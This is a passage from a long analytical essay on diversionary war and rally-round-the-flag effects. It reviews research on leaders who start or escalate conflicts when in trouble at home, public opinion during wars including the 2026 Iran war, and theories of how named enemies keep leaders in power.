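Three features of the study limit what we can learn from it about insecure leaders. Age might affect a leader's appetite for risk as well as the chance of losing office, and if it does, the study's method of separating causes fails. The study also treats an election defeat and a coup as the same event, although Goemans's later work suggests that leaders who fear a coup have much more to gain from fighting than those who fear losing an election. Finally, it counts any year in which a country was still involved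 in a crisis as a year without a new one, so it would not record a leader's decision to double the shelling in a conflict already under way.

### Rivals who keep their distance

Strategic avoidance could explain some of these results. In 1997, Leeds and Davis tested it on 18 democracies from 1952 to 1988. They found that other states started fewer disputes with a democracy when its domestic conditions made it more likely to respond aggressively, and concluded that political vulnerability seems to strengthen deterrence.

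Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, found the same pattern among leaders of all kinds: as the risk of losing office rose, leaders became less likely to be the target of a crisis. This counts against Arena and Bak's argument that diversionary incentives attract attacks. But the explanation depends on a confrontation helping a weak leader, and Chiozza and Goemans found that the risk of becoming a target had no noticeable effect on a leader's chance of staying in office. Rivals may wrongly expect a confrontation to help the leader. They may also have other reasons to hold back, such as waiting for a successor who will offer better terms.

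If leaders start conflicts because of trouble at home, they should also choose their opponents differently. Haynes studied which states countries target when they have riots, strikes and demonstrations, and Peace Science Digest summarises the results in *The House Is On Fire, Should We Go To War?* Governments facing unrest were more likely to start a conflict with a stronger state, and tended to avoid traditional enemies. This fits the competence motive better than the rally motive, but it is weak evidence on whether unrest makes conflict more common overall.

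Other researchers argue that a leader in trouble should choose a territorial dispute, because people care about land they regard as theirs and already know about the dispute. This argument is hard to reconcile with Haynes's result, since territorial disputes are usually with neighbours and old rivals. The two best-known modern cases, eastern Ukraine and the Falkland Islands, are both territorial.

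### Protest in Russia and shelling in Ukraine

The strongest recent evidence for diversion concerns escalation within an existing conflict. After Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, Russian-backed separatists took over parts of Donetsk and Luhansk, the two eastern Ukrainian regions known as Donbas. The Minsk agreements were supposed to stop the fighting, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe sent monitors to record violations. Neither side gained ground over the next seven years, although the conflict killed more than 14,000 people in all.

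Ayers, Blair and colleagues (2026) turned the monitors' daily reports, which drew on patrols, sensors and aerial surveillance, into a dataset for *Diversionary Escalation*. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, it contains 1.87 million ceasefire violations between April 2015 and February 2022, with the place, source, target and tactic of each. The researchers combined it with detailed records of opposition protests inside Russia, and analysed the text of Russian television, radio and newspapers.

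One study found that separatist violence in Ukraine increased after periods of heightened protest in Russia. Russian media coverage of Ukraine also became more hostile when Russians protested. Police crackdowns in Russia coincided with the propaganda and the shelling, although researchers often assume that a government chooses between repressing its opponents and distracting the public.

Ayers and colleagues explain this with a model of a regime facing a possible revolt. People are more willing to join a protest if they think others will join and the regime is weak, so a government that controls much of the news can discourage them by changing what they believe. A border flare-up gives state media something to report and an enemy to blame. In the model, the tactic appeals to a regime on the verge of falling and to one that would survive anyway but faces substantial opposition.

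Escalating an existing conflict is much easier and less risky for such a regime than starting a new war. A government that starts a war has to justify it, move troops and risk a humiliating defeat. In Donbas the guns, the front line and the enemy were already there. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) points out in its account of the research that proxy fighting is also deniable and flexible. A government can let the shelling increase for a few weeks and then die down, without announcing anything. If leaders usually divert attention in this way, that would explain why researchers looking for new crises and wars found so little.

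The design avoids several problems of cross-national studies. It follows one conflict under one Russian president, Vladimir Putin, so differences between countries can't explain the result. The opportunity to fight was also roughly constant, since the two sides faced each other across the same line throughout. Because the violence followed the protests, the result can't be explained simply by Russians protesting against an escalation that had already happened.

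The order of events doesn't exclude a common cause, though. An election or a new round of Western sanctions might bring out protesters and harden the Kremlin's policy towards Ukraine at the same time. The interpretation also depends on how closely Moscow controlled the separatist forces. Russia denied that it was a party to the conflict and blamed Ukraine for the breakdown of the ceasefire. Even if that denial is false, the evidence of the government's purpose is indirect. Ayers and colleagues infer it from a pattern in the violence and the news, not from an order to open fire because of a demonstration in Moscow.

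A record of 1.87 million incidents is large enough for researchers to detect even a modest increase, so the pattern can be clear even if most of the shelling had local or military causes. The data stop in February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion, so they don't show whether that much larger and riskier decision had the same motive.

### Argentina in 1982

The standard example of diversionary war is Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that Argentines call the Malvinas. A military junta under General Leopoldo Galtieri ruled Argentina at the time. The economy was faltering and, according to E-International Relations, inflation had climbed back into three figures. On 30 March, police broke up a large protest led by trade unions in Buenos Aires. Argentine forces landed on the islands three days later, and crowds filled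 the city's main square to cheer the invasion.

According to McClure's *The Falklands War* (2004), the junta did not expect the British to launch a full-scale counter-invasion. Britain sent a naval task force, the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June, and Galtieri was out of office within days. Argentina held elections in 1983.

The protest can't have caused the decision to invade, although the wider discontent behind it might have. The junta had begun planning months earlier, and it took the final decision on 26 March, four days before the protest, during a quarrel over Argentine scrap-metal workers who had landed on the British island of South Georgia. The junta said it was recovering territory that Britain had occupied since 1833, a claim that Argentines of all political views shared.

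The timing also has a military explanation. Britain had decided to withdraw HMS *Endurance*, its patrol ship in the area, which suggested that it cared little about the islands. According to E-International Relations, the junta then brought its invasion plans forward from October to April. It could have done this because it was desperate for a distraction, or because it feared that Britain would respond to the quarrel by sending reinforcements. *The Origins of the South Atlantic War* attributes the decision largely to clear-headed calculation: the gap in strength between the two countries had narrowed, and the junta thought it had a reasonable chance of winning.

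Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino (2021) used recently declassified documents to ask what would have happened under different conditions in the Falklands War. They concluded that the documents cast further doubt on the idea that Argentina's junta went to war to distract from problems at home, and that long-term changes in power and the junta members' psychological biases explain the war better. They drew on prospect theory, which holds that people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Officers who believed they were losing their chance to recover the islands might take a gamble they would otherwise refuse.

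Documents of this kind need careful reading, because a general who has lost a war has good reason to say that he fought for the nation and not for his own popularity. Still, Argentina's military rulers had come close to war with Chile over another group of islands in 1978 before pulling back, so they did not need the particular troubles of 1982 to consider using force over territory.

Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, examined two "most likely" cases for diversion, the Falklands and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in July 1974, when Turkey had a fragile coalition government. He chose them because if a theory has trouble with the cases that should be easiest for it, we should trust it less elsewhere. He found surprisingly little support for diversion in either case.

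Turkey's invasion of Cyprus can also be explained by events on the island. Five days earlier, officers backed by the military government in Athens had overthrown the Cypriot president, and the new leaders favoured union with Greece. Turkey said it was acting as a guarantor of the island's independence and protecting Turkish Cypriots. One can question that justification, or how much of the island Turkey went on to occupy, but the coup was real, and a Turkish government with a comfortable majority might well have sent troops too.

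Fravel's challenge weakens the standard example, Argentina, more than the theory as a whole. Two cases can't show that no leader has ever started a conflict to distract from trouble at home, and a leader may welcome a boost in popularity from a war he wanted for other reasons. But Argentina doesn't settle the matter, even though people often cite it as if it did.

### A menu of bad options

In *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands* (2006), the political scientist Amy Oakes argues that researchers have spent too long looking for a direct link between unrest and war. Her 2012 book develops an alternative, in which a government facing unrest can respond in several ways, including repression, economic reform and conflict abroad. Whether it chooses war depends on which of the other responses it can afford.

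According to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Oakes's *Diversionary War* distinguishes "princely" states from "pauper" states. Oakes expects both to stage diversionary spectacles, meaning displays that fall short of war, but expects paupers to be more likely to fight an actual war. A rich government can buy off protesters or pay for reforms. A poor one may find that war is one of the few options it has left, even though it will have to pay for the war later. This would help explain why the statistical link between unrest and war is weak, because the same amount of unrest would lead to spending in one country, arrests in another and war in a third.

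Russia's government used repression and escalation together during the conflict in Donbas, so governments evidently don't always have to choose between them. Allowing for several possible responses also makes the theory harder to refute, unless researchers say in advance which governments lack alternatives.

Oakes concludes that diversionary war doesn't work, because it increased unrest over the long term in her historical cases. Argentina's generals got no lasting benefit from theirs. But leaders who turn to war because they have no other options are already in serious trouble, and many would have faced more unrest without a war. Her finding is also compatible with Chiozza and Goemans's result that victory roughly halves the risk of losing office, because theirs concerns the period just after a conflict. A leader who expects to lose office soon may care little about unrest years later.

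### What an average can hide

If researchers came to agree that leaders in trouble start no more conflicts, on average, than other leaders, this would show that trouble at home is a poor predictor of war. Someone who predicted an invasion because a president's ratings had collapsed would usually be wrong, and so would someone who treated low ratings as proof of why a war began.

Even if insecurity had no effect on average, some leaders could still be starting conflicts to divert attention from trouble at home. Suppose insecure leaders serve a total of 10,000 years in office. At a normal rate of one new conflict per hundred years in office, they would start 100 conflicts. But insecurity makes most of them more cautious, so over 9,500 of those years the rate falls to 0.8 per hundred, which gives 76 conflicts. The other 500 years belong to leaders who fear prison or death. They start conflicts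 at nearly five times the normal rate, 4.8 per hundred, which adds 24. The total is still 100, so the average effect is zero.

An average effect near zero gives little reassurance to a government that wants to guard against a war that kills a million people. Most datasets give such a war the same weight as a border clash, and one additional war in a century would be undetectable amid the ordinary variation from year to year.

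An average effect near zero also gives no support to the accusation that a particular leader started a conflict because they were in trouble. Someone could defend the theory by saying that real examples are rare, but the accusation would still require evidence about that leader: what they knew, which alternatives they had, and whether they made the decision before or after the trouble that supposedly explains it. These studies all count military action, so they miss leaders who exaggerate a threat in speeches and benefit from the fear without using force.

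## How the public responds to war and threat

Most of the incentives described so far depend on people supporting their leader more when danger appears. Support sometimes rises by a large margin, but the change is usually small, and in many conflicts the leader's ratings fall.

### What counts as a rally

The political scientist John Mueller introduced the phrase "rally round the flag" to research on public opinion in 1970, in a paper on the popularity of American presidents from Truman to Johnson. He listed events that might produce a rally, requiring each to be international, to involve the United States and particularly the president directly, and to be specific, dramatic and sharply focused. The outbreak of the Korean War qualified. A slow worsening of relations with Moscow would not have. The event did not have to go well for the president, so the Soviet launch of Sputnik and the failed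 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba also qualified.

Nor did his approval have to rise afterwards. This is a strength of the definition, since anyone who counts only the crises that made a president more popular will conclude that crises make presidents popular. The best-known cases are all of that kind:

| Event and president | Approval before | Peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 (Kennedy) | 61% | 76% | 61% by June 1963 |
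| Seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, 1979 (Carter) | 38% | 61% | Back to the old level by November 1980 |
| Gulf War, 1991 (George H. W. Bush) | 59% | 89% | 61% by October 1991 |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 (George W. Bush) | 51% | 90% | 68% in November 2002 |

These are Gallup's figures, and a different choice of polls or dates changes them a little. For example, *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) puts Carter's gain at 26 points. All these rallies except the one in 2001 had faded within about a year. Carter and the elder Bush both lost their next elections.

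Rallies on this scale are rare. Morris (2026), in *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, found only three conflicts from the Second World War onwards with a clear double-digit rise in net approval: the Gulf War (29 points), the Second World War (19) and the Iraq War (17). Net approval is the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove, so it rises by two points when one person in a hundred switches from disapproving to approving. A gain of 17 can therefore mean that only eight or nine people in a hundred changed their minds.

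A review of the research, *The Rally Round the Flag Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, concludes that leaders can expect a sizable rally only from the most spectacular crises, such as full-scale war. Presidents' approval also rose by about three points, on average, when an international crisis ended between 1953 and 2016, so a president who wants a small boost might do as well by making peace.

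### Why people rally

One explanation for why people support the president more in a crisis is patriotism. They see him as the representative of the nation instead of a party politician. Another explanation is that normal political argument stops. Opposition leaders hold back their criticism, journalists have little to report except the government's account, and people who usually hear both sides hear only that the president is doing well.

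These accounts differ on what happens when the opposition attacks the president at the start of a crisis. Patriotism should produce a rally anyway, but if rallies depend on the opposition's silence, there shouldn't be one. John Oneal and two colleagues found in 1996 that rallies were larger when both parties supported the president's policy, which favours the second account. But opposition leaders may keep quiet because polls show that their own voters have already rallied, in which case the rally caused their silence rather than resulting from it.

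The timing of rallies suggests that both accounts are partly right. Approval can jump within days, before anyone can know whether the opposition will stay quiet for long, and it tends to fall as criticism returns. Many researchers therefore think patriotism better explains why rallies start, and elite criticism better explains how long they last.

Neither account easily explains why Franklin Roosevelt's approval rose only 12 points after Pearl Harbor, when George W. Bush's rose 35 within a week of September 11. Baum (2002), in *The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon*, started from this puzzle and examined who rallies. Most of a president's own party already approves of him, so new support has to come from independents and opposition voters, especially those who only mildly disapprove. Roosevelt already had 72% approval, which left far fewer people to win over.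 That can't be the whole explanation, though, because he won over about 43% of the people who had not approved of him, while Bush won over 71%.

Baum examined major American uses of force between 1953 and 1998 and found that rallies came mainly from independents and opposition voters, and were larger when the economy was doing badly. This seems to support the theory of diversionary war, since a president in economic trouble has the most to gain, although Baum points out that a president whose approval rises from 30% to 40% has had a large rally and is still unpopular.

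### Conflicts outside the United States

In *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, Seo and Horiuchi (2022) tested the rally effect in 27 countries. They compared opinion before and after the start of 46 militarised disputes, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. People who happen to be surveyed just before a dispute should otherwise resemble those surveyed just after it begins, so a difference in their ratings of their leader is probably an effect of the dispute.

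Across 34,118 responses and 46 militarised disputes, disputes lowered support for the leader on average. This is stronger evidence than a list of famous cases in which support rose, because nobody chose the disputes for their effect on the polls. But most militarised disputes are minor, so we can't infer much from this average about how the public responds to an invasion. The backlash was also weaker in some circumstances.

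Full-scale war can still produce very large rallies. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's approval rose from about 30% to 90%. Vladimir Putin's rose from 69% in January to 83% in March, although Russians may have been afraid to criticise him to a pollster. Putin had told them that the invasion was self-defence.

A rally can also happen without a human enemy. In the first four months of 2020, approval of eleven heads of government tended to rise as confirmed COVID-19 cases rose in their countries.

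### Terrorism and civil liberties

Researchers have studied public reactions to terrorism far more than reactions to other threats. *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2022) combined 326 studies from 1985 to 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents. Some compared opinion before and after an attack, some showed people news about terrorism, and many asked people how worried they were.

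Godefroidt converted all the results into correlations, on which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of about 0.13 corresponds to a shift of roughly seven points on a 100-point scale of how warmly someone feels towards a group or party. The same arithmetic gives the other shifts in this table:

| Attitude | Average correlation | Approximate shift out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rally effects, all studies | 0.090 | 5 |
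| Rally effects, studies of September 11 | 0.224 | 13 |
| Rally effects, all other studies | 0.061 | 3 |
| Hostility towards other groups | 0.126 | 7 |
| Support for stricter security at the expense of civil liberties | 0.164 | 9 |

The rally effect depends heavily on one attack and one president. The average correlation was 0.155 in American studies, practically zero in Israeli ones and 0.053 elsewhere. Godefroidt also found signs that researchers had published strong rally results more readily than weak ones, so the small average may still be too high. In Europe, *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?* (Naegel, Nivette and Czymara, 2024) concluded that much of the evidence for rallies came from unusual cases, such as the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*.

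The link between terrorism and attitudes to civil liberties is nearly twice as strong as the average rally effect. Terrorism may not cause all of it, because people who already favour strict policing may worry more about terrorists. The correlation with conservative attitudes in general was 0.072 in studies that used a specific attack, less than half the figure in studies that asked people about their fears.

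Better evidence comes from Britain, where an online tool that helps voters compare parties was collecting thousands of opinions a day when terrorists attacked London Bridge in 2017 and again in 2019. Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez (2022), in *Islamist Terrorism Continues to Affect Political Attitudes*, compared answers given before and after each attack. They found that both attacks increased support for restrictive security policies, so people had not simply become used to terrorism.

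A leader may therefore gain new powers without becoming more popular. Someone who blames the prime minister for failing to prevent a bombing can still want the police to have wider powers of arrest. In the manufactured-threat argument, the rally comes before the new powers, but fear could produce support for those powers directly.

Most of this research concerns Islamist terrorism in Western countries. Only seven of Godefroidt's 326 studies took place outside the West, and very few dealt with right-wing terrorism, so the results may not apply to other kinds of threat.

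### Whether threats unite political parties

An outside threat might also help a leader by making political opponents less hostile to one another. American politicians often say that the country was less divided when Americans feared the Soviet Union.

Myrick (2021), in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?*, tested two ways an external threat could reduce partisan polarisation in the United States. It might give both parties the same information about an adversary, or it might make people think of themselves as Americans first and party supporters second. Myrick analysed the text of speeches in Congress to see whether security threats made the parties' views of foreign adversaries more alike, and used polls to see whether threats reduced voters' dislike of the other party. Myrick also ran a survey experiment that emphasised the danger from China. Threats explained little about polarisation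 in any of this evidence. People's responses depended on domestic political conditions when the threat appeared.

A later experiment, *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, gave Americans real warnings about China from either the Biden or the Trump administration. Democrats and Republicans both became more supportive of an assertive foreign policy, whichever administration had issued the warning. But because both parties moved by similar amounts, the gap between them stayed about the same. They also disliked each other as much as before.

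A frightening message can therefore win support for a tougher policy from people who still dislike the leader delivering it. This result resembles the finding on civil liberties, but it comes from people who read about a distant rival, which is a much weaker experience than living through an attack.

### The war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a full-scale air attack on Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In the *New York Times* average that Ramsay and Gallagher use, President Trump's approval was 41% just before the attack and 39% on 7 April, when the two sides announced a ceasefire. By mid-August it was five points below its pre-war level.

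Ramsay and Gallagher of the University of Maryland reviewed the high-quality polls from the first two months of the war. Support for the military action was 50% in a Fox News poll taken as the war began, but 41% in a CNN poll from the same days and 44% in a Marist poll soon afterwards. Support then declined, from 40% in early March to 30% in July in Quinnipiac University's polls.

They conclude that no rally reached majority level. This is a stricter test than Mueller's, since a rally is a rise in support and can still leave supporters in the minority. Support for the war itself may have rallied slightly. A poll before the attack had found support for attacking Iran as low as about 21%, according to Reason's *The New Forever War in Iran Keeps the Dog Wagging*. Some people perhaps accepted the war once it had started, though differences in the questions could also explain why later support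 was higher. The president's own approval didn't rise.

The polls also show that people distinguished between a real threat and an imminent one. In the Fox News poll, 61% agreed that Iran posed a real threat to national security, but a week later 59% told Quinnipiac that it had not posed an imminent military threat. *The political consequences of the Iran war* (Brookings, 2026) reports that only 25% accepted the administration's claim of an imminent threat, which, if true, would have made an immediate attack necessary.

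Majorities also wanted Congress to have a say. CNN found that 62% thought Trump should need its approval for further military action, and Quinnipiac found that 59% thought he should have obtained it before attacking. Only 51% supported a war-powers resolution in response to a longer question, which explained that it would require some troops to leave the region. The House passed such a resolution by 215 votes to 208, with four Republicans in favour. The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected one by 51 votes to 48 on 19 November.

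Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November. The Korea Times' *After midterm loss, Trump is left to weigh his next move* (2026) describes a survey of more than 100,000 voters in which about six in ten said the war was the wrong decision. Only a third said the war was crucial to their vote, while about half said so of the cost of living or government corruption. These answers understate the war's influence if voters who cited the cost of living were angry about petrol prices, which the war had raised. Vice President JD Vance wrote that the war was the reason Republicans lost. Trump said this was largely true, because of petrol prices, but that he would make the same decision again.

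DeCamp's *US Has Bombed Iran’s Coast Almost Every Other Day* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that American aircraft bombed Iran's coast almost every other day in late November, as fighting in the Strait of Hormuz reached its highest intensity since the summer.

### The accusation that the war was a diversion

Reason magazine argues that Trump had political reasons to want a war. His approval was near 40% in an election year, the economy was causing trouble, and the release of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had disappointed his supporters. The magazine points out that the administration kept changing its explanation for the war. It accepts that the conflict has real causes going back decades, but argues that even an unpopular war can help a president by drawing attention away from other problems.

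The administration's stated reasons included Iran's nuclear programme and the danger of imminent attacks. Sanders and Catalini (2026) report in *How views on Trump's handling of Iran have shifted* that Trump's main early aims also included weakening Iran's military and destroying its navy and air force. He still gave the nuclear reason after the election, saying "we cannot allow Iran to have a nuclear weapon" (JNS, *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'*, 2026).

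No public evidence establishes that Trump started the war for political gain. The changing explanations would fit a president hiding his motive, but also one who had several reasons or hadn't thought them through. The war's unpopularity doesn't disprove the accusation, which concerns what he expected in February. Reason cites reporting that he thought Americans would rally, but expecting a rally wouldn't show that he attacked to get one. The claim that he only wanted to distract the public from other issues is especially hard to test, since every major war does that.

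The government's behaviour before the midterms fits diversion poorly, because strikes that voters don't know about can't rally or distract them. Nash (2026), in *Donald Trump Just Did the Unthinkable*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that American forces struck Iran's Qeshm Island the day before the vote, and that the government had kept several recent strikes from the public. Trump was meanwhile saying there had been no fighting for months. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Has Not Disclosed Most US Strikes on Iran*, relays a similar account from NBC News, covering the two months to mid-November.

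Middle Eastern officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had privately suggested Trump might be more willing to resume major strikes after the election, when he would have little left to lose politically. If they are right, the election was restraining him in the months before it, the opposite of what we would expect if he were using the war to distract from problems at home. Their account doesn't explain why he started the war in February.

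### Polarisation or the wrong kind of war

One explanation for the missing rally is that Americans have become too divided to unite behind any president. For example, suppose the president has the approval of 90% of his own party's voters, who make up 30% of the electorate, 5% of opposition voters, who make up another 30%, and 35% of the remaining 40%. His overall approval is 42.5%. If a crisis led half of everyone who disapproved of him to change their minds, his approval would rise by about 29 points. If no opposition voters changed their minds but half of the other disapprovers did, it would still rise by 14.5 points.

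So polarisation can halve a rally without preventing it, if independents respond. But in April 2026, two-thirds of independents and 89% of Democrats opposed the war. Some of those independents no doubt vote like Democrats, but loyalty to the opposing party probably doesn't fully explain why there was no rally.

The war also lacked most of the conditions that accompanied earlier rallies. Iran had not recently attacked the United States, and an article in Small Wars Journal argues that rallies are strongest when people see their country as the victim of an unprovoked attack. *Rally Round the Flag* concludes from the American record that rallies happened only when most people believed military action was necessary to maintain or restore national honour, usually after a humiliation. Iran was a familiar and disliked enemy, but that evidently wasn't enough to produce a rally.

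The administration had done little to prepare the public, and 62% said in early March that it had not clearly explained its reasons. Many Democrats objected that Trump had bypassed Congress, and some of his own prominent supporters, including the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, opposed the war. Both main accounts of rallies would therefore have predicted a weak one, even in a less divided country.

The missing conditions seem the better explanation, because they would account for the independents as well as the Democrats. But this is only one war, under an unusually divisive president, and polarisation may itself have helped keep the opposition vocal. An unprovoked attack on the United States under an equally unpopular president would be a much better test. If a rally depends on the enemy appearing to strike first, a leader who wants one has more reason to provoke or fabricate an attack than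 to start a war openly.

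## How a named enemy keeps a leader in place

Most rallies in public support fade within a year, yet some leaders campaign against the same enemy for a decade. When the danger is a person or a group, a leader can blame it for the government's failures, ask the country to unite against it, and accuse critics of working for it. A flood or a recession also frightens people, but it has no intentions or allies, so a leader can't plausibly accuse critics of working for it.

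### Conflict and cohesion

The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave the classic account in a 1908 essay on conflict. He argued that a group at peace can let its members act independently, but a group in a fight has to act together, so it centralises and tolerates less dissent. Complete victory can therefore harm a group, and Simmel thought it might be politically wise for some groups to keep a few enemies. He also saw that a fight can break up a group, because it pushes members so close together that they must either settle their differences or part for good.

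Lewis Coser, an American sociologist, turned Simmel's essay into a set of propositions in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) and added two conditions for an outside threat to unite a group. Members must already think the group worth preserving, and they must see the threat as aimed at all of them. If half a country expects an invader to free it from the other half, an invasion will divide the country further.

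In Coser's account, the threat need not be real. Small, rigid groups that demand total commitment, such as sects and some revolutionary parties, search for enemies, and an imaginary one can unite them as well as a real one. When they run short of outside enemies, they look for traitors among their own members.

The conditions are sensible but hard to apply in advance. If a country doesn't unite against a threat, one can always say afterwards that it wasn't cohesive enough.

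### Schmitt's friends and enemies

Simmel and Coser described how an enemy changes a group. The German jurist Carl Schmitt went further in *The Concept of the Political* (1932), arguing that the distinction between friend and enemy defines politics, much as the distinction between good and evil defines morality. Schmitt meant a public enemy, who need not be wicked or personally hated, but the conflict must be one that could end in killing. He held that the state decides who the enemy is, and that the enemy can be inside the country.

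Schmitt presented his theory as a description of politics, not as advice to invent enemies. But he joined the Nazi party in 1933, and a year later he defended Hitler's murder of political rivals as lawful. Scholars still disagree about how much the theory influenced these actions. At the least, it gave citizens no standard for judging whether their ruler had named the wrong enemy.

Liberals object that most politics consists of arguments about taxes, schools and roads between people who expect to go on living together. Elections work only if the losers regard the winners as opponents rather than enemies and hand over power. Countries do sometimes have real enemies, but that doesn't make enmity the basis of politics.

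Schmitt answered that liberals have enemies too and are less honest about it. He argued that when they fight in the name of humanity, they treat the other side as less than human. That is a fair complaint about some wars, but it does little to answer the objection about politics at home, where the disagreement is mostly about who may judge whether someone is an enemy. A liberal constitution lets courts, parliaments and newspapers dispute the government's judgment. Schmitt denied that any neutral third party could settle the question, so a leader who agrees with him can treat disputing that judgment as disloyal.

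### Fear of the other side's leader

An enemy can also keep a leader in office when his supporters want him gone. *The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies* (Padro i Miquel, 2006) seeks to explain why some African rulers after independence kept the support of the people they were robbing.

In the model, a country has two ethnic groups, and the leader needs the backing of his own. He taxes both groups, but the other group more heavily, and gives jobs and favours only to his own. His supporters can throw him out whenever they like, and if they do, they pay no taxes that year. But the country has no settled rules of succession, so the other group may seize power in the confusion. The most the leader can take from his supporters in a year, after subtracting the value of the favours, is

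*d* × (*k* − *o*) × *G*

where *d* is how much people value next year compared with this one, *k* is the group's chance of still holding power next year if it backs its leader, *o* is its chance if it ousts him, and *G* is how much better off its members are, over their lifetimes, with their own leader in power than with the other group's.

Suppose *d* is 0.9, *k* is 0.9, *o* is 0.5 and *G* is 10. The leader can take 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.5) × 10, or 3.6 a year, from his supporters. Ousting him would save them 3.6 this year but raise their expected future losses by the same amount, so they are barely willing to keep him. If the two groups are alike, the excluded group loses 6.4 a year. The difference of 2.8 a year adds up to a lifetime gap of 10 because whichever group holds power usually keeps it. Everyone would prefer a leader who took less, but each group keeps supporting a leader who takes this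 much.

An orderly succession would remove most of the leader's hold over his group. If the group had an 85% chance of keeping power after ousting him, he could take only 0.45. A predatory leader therefore has good reason not to groom an heir.

The fear also spreads from one group to the other. Suppose the first group plants coffee, which it can't easily move or replace, and this doubles the extra burden that a leader from the other group could impose on it. Its own leader can now take 5.9 from it instead of 3.6, because his supporters have more to fear. The second group then has more to fear from his rule, so its own leader can in turn take 4.9 from it, although its exposure hasn't changed.

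Everyone in this model is correctly informed, and the other group's leader really would be worse for the supporters. But a leader could gain by exaggerating how much worse. By the formula, if he persuaded his supporters that *G* was 15, he could take 5.4 from them without changing anything else.

Padro i Miquel's examples fit the model, but he designed it with them in mind. When Daniel arap Moi succeeded Jomo Kenyatta in Kenya in 1978, members of Moi's Kalenjin group replaced Kenyatta's Gikuyu throughout the state. In Ghana, every government taxed cocoa heavily except the one led by Kofi Busia, who came from a cocoa-growing region.

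Evidence from rural India is a more independent check. Some villages reserve political office for a particular group, so voters from that group can reject a bad leader without handing power to another group. Anderson and Francois, in *Reservations and the Politics of Fear*, argue that this should improve government unless the group is extremely strong or extremely weak, and they found that pattern in data from the villages.

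Foreign enemies can also help keep a leader in power. Liporace, who modelled war as a deterrent to revolt, argues that an enemy helps a leader more by looking dangerous than by being hated. In Liporace's reading of Serbia under Slobodan Milošević, mass protest returned when the Bosnian war ended in the mid-1990s, subsided when NATO bombed the country in 1999, and brought him down in 2000, after the fighting had stopped. The timing fits the argument, but by 2000 a lost war and a ruined economy had also given Serbs reason to turn against him.

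### Who supplies the hatred

Padro i Miquel took hostility between groups as given. In *The Political Economy of Hatred*, Glaeser (2004) asked when politicians have a reason to create that hostility and why voters believe what they hear.

In Glaeser's model, politicians can pay to spread a false story that a group is dangerous, and voters can't tell whether the story is true unless they take the trouble to check. Suppose voters think there is a 10% chance that the group is dangerous. They are certain to hear the story if it is true, and they think there is a 50% chance that a politician would spread it even if the group were harmless. A sensible voter who hears the story should then raise the estimate of danger from 10% to 18%. The story is still probably false, but an 18% chance of danger may be enough to make people avoid the group.

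Checking the story benefits a voter personally only by letting them drop needless precautions. If avoiding the group's shops and streets makes a voter worse off by 10 units, checking is worth about 8. Checking is worth nothing to someone who never meets the group, because they lose nothing by avoiding it. Nor will anyone check in order to vote better, since a single vote won't change the result. Contact with the group should therefore reduce hatred, because it gives people a reason to find out the truth and makes it easier to do so. Education should also reduce hatred by making the truth easier to find out.

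Politicians spread stories that vilify a group when their own policies would hurt that group more than their opponents' policies would. Opponents of redistribution vilify poor minorities, and supporters vilify rich ones. A group with little political power is a safer target because it can't punish the politician at the polls. By this reasoning, foreigners are especially attractive targets, since they can't vote.

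Glaeser's main example is the American South. In the late nineteenth century the Populists, who wanted to redistribute wealth, sought the votes of poor black farmers. Their conservative opponents responded with stories of black crime. Glaeser searched the *Atlanta Constitution* for articles about murder and rape by black men, and found that such articles became steadily more common after the Civil War and less common after 1900. By then the Populists had given up on black voters and adopted racist policies themselves. In Glaeser's model, the stories stopped being useful once no party was defending their targets.

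The newspaper count is rough, as Glaeser acknowledges, because it does not adjust for the number of crimes. The model also depends on voters not knowing who is behind a story. This condition fits an anonymous pamphlet better than a poster with the government's name on it, although Glaeser suggests that people may forget where they heard a story.

### Whether people want an enemy

Glaeser's voters believe in an enemy because finding out the truth is too much trouble. Some psychologists think people also find enemies comforting, because they can watch, understand and perhaps defeat an enemy, whereas disease, accidents and unemployment strike at random. The anthropologist Ernest Becker proposed this in 1969, and Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild tested it in four experiments in *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (2010).

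The most political of these experiments took place during the 2008 US presidential campaign. Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* describes how some University of Kansas students considered statements about serious hazards, such as "I have control over whether I am exposed to a disease", while a comparison group considered trivial ones, such as how much television they watched. The students then said whether they thought the candidate they opposed was trying to steal the election. Those who had considered the hazards believed this more strongly.

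In the other experiments:

- People who generally felt little control over their lives credited a personal enemy with more influence after a reminder of outside hazards.
- Students who read that the government couldn't cope with the recession or with crime were more likely to blame misfortunes on an enemy than students who read that it could.
- When people's sense of control was under threat, thinking about an enemy of uncertain power made the world seem less risky and made them feel more in control.

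Sullivan, Landau, Rothschild and Lucas Keefer described later experiments in a book edited by van Prooijen and van Lange. In one, students read that young Americans like themselves were to blame for climate change. Those who then read about oil companies felt less guilty than those who read about the Amish, and they became less willing to act on the problem. Both effects could help a leader with failures to explain.

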